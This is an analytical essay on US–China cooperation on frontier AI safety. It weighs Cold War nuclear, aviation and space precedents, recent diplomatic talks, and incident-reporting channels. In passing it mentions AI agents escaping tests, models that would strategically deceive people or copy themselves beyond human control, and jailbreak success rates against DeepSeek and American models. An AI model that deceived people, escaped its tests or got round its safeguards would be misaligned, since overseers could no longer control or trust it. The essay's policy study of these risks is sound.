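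Routine contact is also much easier in civil work. Reactor operators met through WANO, and airlines meet foreign inspectors whenever they fly abroad. The American and Chinese weapons laboratories had only a few years of visits, which depended mostly on a handful of people, so one political scandal could end them. American engineers did work with Russia on warheads despite the secrecy, but in that case both arsenals were legal under the treaty, the two countries had comparable knowledge, and Washington feared that a bankrupt Russian state would lose control of its weapons.

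## Frontier AI: the case for these precedents and where they fail

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model can write software, answer questions about biology and, as an agent, carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. The same abilities could help someone attack a power grid or engineer a pathogen, whichever country the model came from. Several writers have therefore proposed that the United States and China cooperate on AI safety, as Cold War rivals did on the safety of older technologies. The two governments started discussing such cooperation in 2026.

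### The precedents people cite

Daniel Castro argued in China Daily in 2025 that the United States and China could do joint research, report incidents and test models for weaknesses without having the same laws. A summary by ITIF, the Washington technology institute where he works, compares this with US–Soviet collaboration on nuclear safety during the Cold War. The Cold War period of that collaboration was brief, since American and Soviet regulators signed their memorandum on reactor safety only in 1988 and the main joint work on warheads came after the Soviet Union dissolved.

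In a Foreign Affairs essay, *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) cite aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but follow the same safety standards. This is a weak precedent for rival states, because most of the governments behind the two companies are military allies. Russian and Chinese manufacturers that sought Western certificates for their airliners are a closer match, and they had much more difficulty than Boeing and Airbus.

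Knight and Singer's example from gene editing is better. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced he had edited the genes of newborn twins to try to make them resistant to HIV. After an international outcry, China punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind and required central approval for research on editing human genes. Knight and Singer say many of China's rules now match Western ones, "at least on paper". But China gave up little by banning the practice, because edited babies gave it no military or commercial advantage.

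RAND uses the coded locks on nuclear weapons as its precedent. It credits earlier contact between experts with making cooperation on the locks possible, and recommends that Americans get to know Chinese AI specialists now in case they need to cooperate later. That account fits the Russian warhead programme of the 1990s well, but not the early 1960s, when an American official could simply describe the locks in a speech. The lesson for AI therefore depends on how much safety work is as simple as an early lock. A rule about reporting accidents might be, but a method for finding hidden behaviour in a model probably isn't.

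Many scholars doubt that nuclear history applies to AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from that history and collected the usual objections: AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, comes largely from private companies and changes quickly, and experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even where it fails, because it helps to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is true, but it only justifies studying the precedents and does not show that AI policy should copy them.

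### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The first official talks on AI between the United States and China, in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. Knight and Singer blame a mismatch between the delegations, since the United States sent technical experts while China sent diplomats who dealt more with foreign policy and chip controls. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi stated that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls this their first substantive joint statement on AI's risks to national security.

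Talks resumed under President Trump. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). Global Times reported that officials held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of their regular trade negotiations (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

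Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives China's version). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The governments made the commitments in separate but nearly identical statements, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government called it AI.

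Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the leaders met on 19 November, he instead announced that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work. Bessent's account of the results, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), included neither an exchange on testing nor a working incident channel.

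### Which work carries the least risk

Bucknall and colleagues offer the most systematic answer to what the two countries could safely do together. They ask whether joint work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage. They then apply these four criteria to four areas of technical work:

| Area | Effect on capabilities | Secrets at risk | Openings for harm |
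|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: confirming a claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model | Small, if both sides already know what they are checking | Details of chips and data-centre security | A hidden flaw could let a cheat pass |
| Protocols: agreed procedures, such as how to report an incident | Minimal, since they set down shared knowledge | Few, unless they are very detailed | No access to AI systems, but states may steer standards to suit themselves |
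| Infrastructure: shared software or computers | Developers could reuse them to build stronger models | Possibly details of national systems | Tampering, or misuse of computing power |
| Evaluation: tests of what a model can or will do | Some testing techniques also improve performance | Knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks, in some tests | Joint tests may require access to the models |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are "less-challenging" than infrastructure and evaluation, but they don't call any area safe or advise rivals to avoid the harder two. Difficulty also varies within each area. For example, testing whether a model produces biased text reveals few secrets, while testing whether it can break into a power company may require knowing how the company defends itself.

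The study compares risks but not benefits, and the least risky work may also be the least useful. Protocols reveal little because they mostly contain what everybody already knows. ICAO's early annexes were much the same, yet airlines gained a great deal from having one set of rules instead of dozens.

Methods for evaluating a model can also help developers improve it. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it better at many tasks. Testers need such techniques to discover the most a model can do, and some developers have built them into their products.

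Knight and Singer nevertheless make testing central to their proposal. The two countries would share how to organise tests but not the tactics or the findings. For instance, scientists could put people with different levels of expertise in a secure laboratory and see whether an AI model helps them make a compound faster or more accurately than published papers do. The countries could agree on security for the laboratory and on harmless compounds to stand in for dangerous ones, without revealing how their experts get a model to help. They would also discuss safeguards, covering the filters and usage limits around a model but not its inner workings.

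The two proposals are closer than they look, and Singer co-wrote both. Knight and Singer leave out the techniques that make evaluation risky, according to the other study. That may leave little, though, because much of a good tester's skill is tacit knowledge of what to try next. NASA's engineers needed years of meetings with their Soviet counterparts to share such knowledge.

### Safety work that makes models better

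The most common objection to joint work is that a safer model is often a more capable one. RAND gives three examples. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it more helpful and honest, or more loyal to the Chinese Communist Party. A test of a model's skill at cyberattacks can also be used to train that skill. And research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which are especially valuable to Chinese companies that can't buy the best chips.

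Better safety can also encourage riskier use. Suppose an army lets an AI system make 100 decisions a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of a serious mistake. It should expect one serious mistake a year. If a new safety technique halves that chance but the army responds by letting the system make 300 decisions a year, it should expect 1.5. Hatz describes a mathematical model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety similarly increased the danger by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

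China's researchers could discover most of these techniques themselves, so withholding them would only delay China. RAND accepts this but thinks a lead of a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. A stronger reply is that the objection is serious only for training methods, research on models' internal workings and tests of dangerous abilities. It hardly applies to incident reporting or common standards for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

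Older safety work also improved performance as a side effect. WANO's advice, for example, helped Soviet-designed reactors run for more hours, but American operators had no reason to mind if a Ukrainian plant produced more electricity.

### Rivalry over the technology itself

The Cold War rivals competed over missiles and influence much more than over who had the better airliner or power reactor. With AI, the civilian product is a main object of the competition, and the US government does mind if Chinese AI improves. In May, Bessent said that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance". On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent insisted that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with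 competition".

Chinese officials could reasonably fear that safety talks are meant to keep China behind. Bessent said Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead, Lawder reports. Former American officials have recommended the talks as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). That argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials who read it a good reason to say less. China publicly described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, emphasising development rather than restraint (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

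The Soviet Union had a similar suspicion in 1946, when the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body's control. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who think Moscow rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They warn that rivals won't see an AI proposal as fair either if it locks in one country's advantage.

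Spaceflight is the best counterexample to the claim that rivals can't cooperate where they compete directly, because the two superpowers raced each other in space and still docked their spacecraft. But they agreed to the joint flight only after the Americans had won the race to the Moon, and they divided the work so that neither side looked like the junior partner. AI has no obvious finish line, and each side may believe that the decisive part of the race is still ahead.

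This difference affects all AI safety work, including incident reporting. A government that reports an AI agent's escape from a test also reveals that the agent was capable of escaping. Equal obligations can reduce the suspicion but not remove it. An incident channel places the same obligations on both countries and limits neither country's models, so it is easier to defend in Beijing than a cap on computing power.

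### No accepted test of danger

Soviet engineers could measure how much an RBMK's reactivity rose when its water turned to steam, change the fuel and the absorbers, and measure again. AI developers have no comparable measure of how likely a model is to do serious harm. Bucknall and colleagues judged in 2025 that methods for proving mathematically that software meets its specification were "severely underdeveloped" for language models and complex agents. Ordinary test scores can also mislead, because a model may have seen the questions during training.

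The two governments also mean different things by safety. According to Knight and Singer, Chinese regulators have traditionally concentrated on "content security", which means preventing politically unwelcome answers. A Chinese regulator could therefore approve a model that an American tester finds dangerous, even if neither has made a mistake.

The gap is narrowing, however. China's updated safety framework of September 2025 covers the risks that AI could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and that it could copy itself beyond human control. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models for seven kinds of serious risk. It found biological and chemical risks in most of them and signs that several would deceive people strategically. Knight and Singer say this resembles what leading American developers have found. The similarity is some evidence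 that the two groups of testers are looking for the same things, though they could also share the same mistaken assumptions.

Rivals can also take precautions without agreeing on why something failed. NASA and Roscosmos never publicly agreed on why the space station's tunnel cracked, but they agreed to keep it closed. The lack of an accepted test is therefore a serious obstacle to anything like a type certificate for AI, or to a rule forbidding models above a certain level of danger. It matters much less for incident reporting, which needs a definition of an incident but not an explanation of its cause.

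### Slow standards for fast-changing models

A new ICAO standard typically takes about two years. If developers replaced their leading models every four months, an illustrative figure, they would go through six generations in that time. Knight and Singer add that AI systems keep changing after release and that people find uses for them that the developers never expected, so a test before release can't establish that a system is safe, as it largely can for a new aircraft.

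Standards that specify results rather than methods go out of date more slowly, and Bucknall and colleagues recommend them for agreements between governments. ICAO's aircraft design rules roughly follow this approach and leave the numbers to national codes. But AI has fewer national codes to supply the numbers, and claims to meet a requirement that a model be "adequately secure" are easy to make but hard to check.

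The speed of change is mainly a problem for detailed technical standards, since communication procedures last much longer. The links between air traffic controllers in Anchorage, Tokyo and Khabarovsk didn't depend on the type of missing aircraft, and a procedure for asking about a runaway AI agent need not depend on the model.

### Trade secrets and reputations

Private companies build most frontier models and guard their methods closely. Aircraft manufacturers also guard their methods, but they show their designs to the authority that certifies them, not to each other. IATA's database of anonymous incident reports works similarly. An AI company could report to its own government or to a trusted third party. Bucknall and colleagues describe research into ways of checking how well a company protects its model weights without seeing the weights. Trade secrets are therefore a greater obstacle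 to joint testing than to a shared reporting form.

Trade secrets also affect working ties between researchers. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other foreign country. But most American papers on the subject have no foreign authors, and academics who publish openly often know little about the newest models inside companies. The Apollo–Soyuz agreements, by contrast, worked partly because the engineers who negotiated them also designed the hardware.

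Ding and Li's work on WANO also raises the question of whether AI companies share a reputation as nuclear operators do. A disaster with a Chinese AI model could lead American politicians to restrict American models, much as Chernobyl turned Italian voters against Italy's reactors. That risk would give American companies a reason to help Chinese developers prevent such a disaster.

There are good reasons to doubt that they would help. A household can't easily choose which reactor its electricity comes from, but a customer who loses confidence in one chatbot can switch to another in minutes. American companies can therefore gain from a competitor's failure, and they can advertise that their own models are safer. In US government tests that Knight and Singer cite, DeepSeek's R1-0528, a Chinese model, gave harmful answers 94 per cent of the time when testers used common methods of getting round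 its safeguards, against 8 per cent for comparable American models. A company with the better figure has more to gain from publicising it than from helping DeepSeek improve.

That looks more like the start of a certification club than of a reputation collective. A frightening enough accident might change this by making the public distrust all AI. Nuclear operators, too, founded WANO only after an accident, at Chernobyl.

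### Split markets

One of the main reasons Russian and Chinese manufacturers adopted Western aviation rules was to gain access to foreign markets. Export controls weaken that incentive for AI. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own. If the United States withholds its best chips from China, it can't use them to spread its safety rules, and China has less reason to comply as it learns to do without them.

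Customers in other countries may have more influence. A bank in Indonesia or Brazil could refuse to use any model, American or Chinese, that had not passed a recognised test. Companies from both countries would then have a commercial reason to meet the same standard, even if they could not sell to each other. But somebody would first have to devise a test that both sides trusted. Countries can also use standards against their competitors. Bucknall and colleagues regard such behaviour as exceptional, but they describe how Chinese companies and officials promoted telecommunications standards that suited Chinese industry and then required foreign companies in China to follow them.

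The division of markets makes shared certification harder but does little to hinder exchanges of information. The United States sold the Soviet Union few, if any, airliners, yet the two countries still set up the North Pacific links.

### Software that anyone can copy

WANO's reviewers can visit a reactor because it stays in one place, but an AI model is a set of files that can be copied easily. Anyone who has the files can run them on suitable hardware in another country and modify them, perhaps by removing the safeguards. An inspector who approved one copy would know nothing about a modified one, and a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall them.

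However, copying helps inspectors in one way, because unmodified copies of a model have the same weaknesses, whereas two reactors of the same design can age differently or have different welding faults. A tester who finds a dangerous flaw in one copy of a model has found it in all of them, without having to travel from site to site.

Inspectors could also concentrate on hardware, because training a frontier model takes large data centres full of specialised chips. They might be able to confirm how much computing power a company had used without learning what it had built. Bucknall and colleagues compare this approach with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, so each country knew in advance how much the others could see. They warn that inspectors in a data centre could still learn about its security, and that the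 methods for checking computing power are at an early stage.

The difficulty of inspecting copies of a model would undermine any agreement to limit what models can do, because somebody would have to check compliance, but it doesn't prevent countries from exchanging advice. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest but vital. If each country makes its own models safer for its own reasons, neither has to inspect the other's.

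### What an incident channel could do

Incident reporting avoids most of these difficulties, and Castro, RAND, and Bucknall and colleagues all favour some form of it. But it is the work most vulnerable to developers and governments hiding or disputing failures. Swedish instruments detected Chernobyl's fallout, but no instrument in another country can detect a model misbehaving inside a company's own computers. The better comparison is the 1975 Leningrad reactor accident, which the Soviet authorities concealed even from operators of the same kind of reactor.

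Outsiders therefore learn of only some failures. Bucknall and colleagues point out that existing databases of AI incidents rely on news articles. They think data on incidents that never became public may also be crucial for estimating risks.

For the same reason, silence on an incident channel would be poor evidence of safety. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20 per cent chance of a serious incident in the other country in a given three months. Its developers notice half of such incidents, and its government passes on half of those, so a quarter reach the channel. If three months go by without a report, the chance that an incident happened is

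(0.20 × 0.75) ÷ (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80) ≈ 0.16

The silence has lowered the estimate only from 20 to 16 per cent. If outsiders could detect 95 per cent of incidents, as they probably could with a large release of radiation, the same silence would lower it to about 1 per cent.

A channel would be more useful once an incident had crossed a border, because the victim would then know that something had happened. If a Chinese bank found an American AI agent inside its network, Chinese officials would urgently need to know whether it was an attack or an experiment gone wrong. Controllers around the North Pacific got their direct links to settle the same kind of question about stray aircraft. Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and a channel could help with that even if neither government trusted the other to volunteer its failures.

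American officials could answer such a question only if American companies had told them about the agent. China may be better prepared. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, and suggested that the United States could learn from China's experience.

The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. Bucknall and colleagues say a common definition could make the two countries' domestic reporting systems compatible. They add that any protocol would have to specify how serious an incident must be to trigger sharing, what information to share and with whom. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents had a fairly clear trigger, dangerous fallout that could cross a border. The September 2026 statements promised a channel for AI incidents without defining an incident or setting a deadline for reporting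 one.
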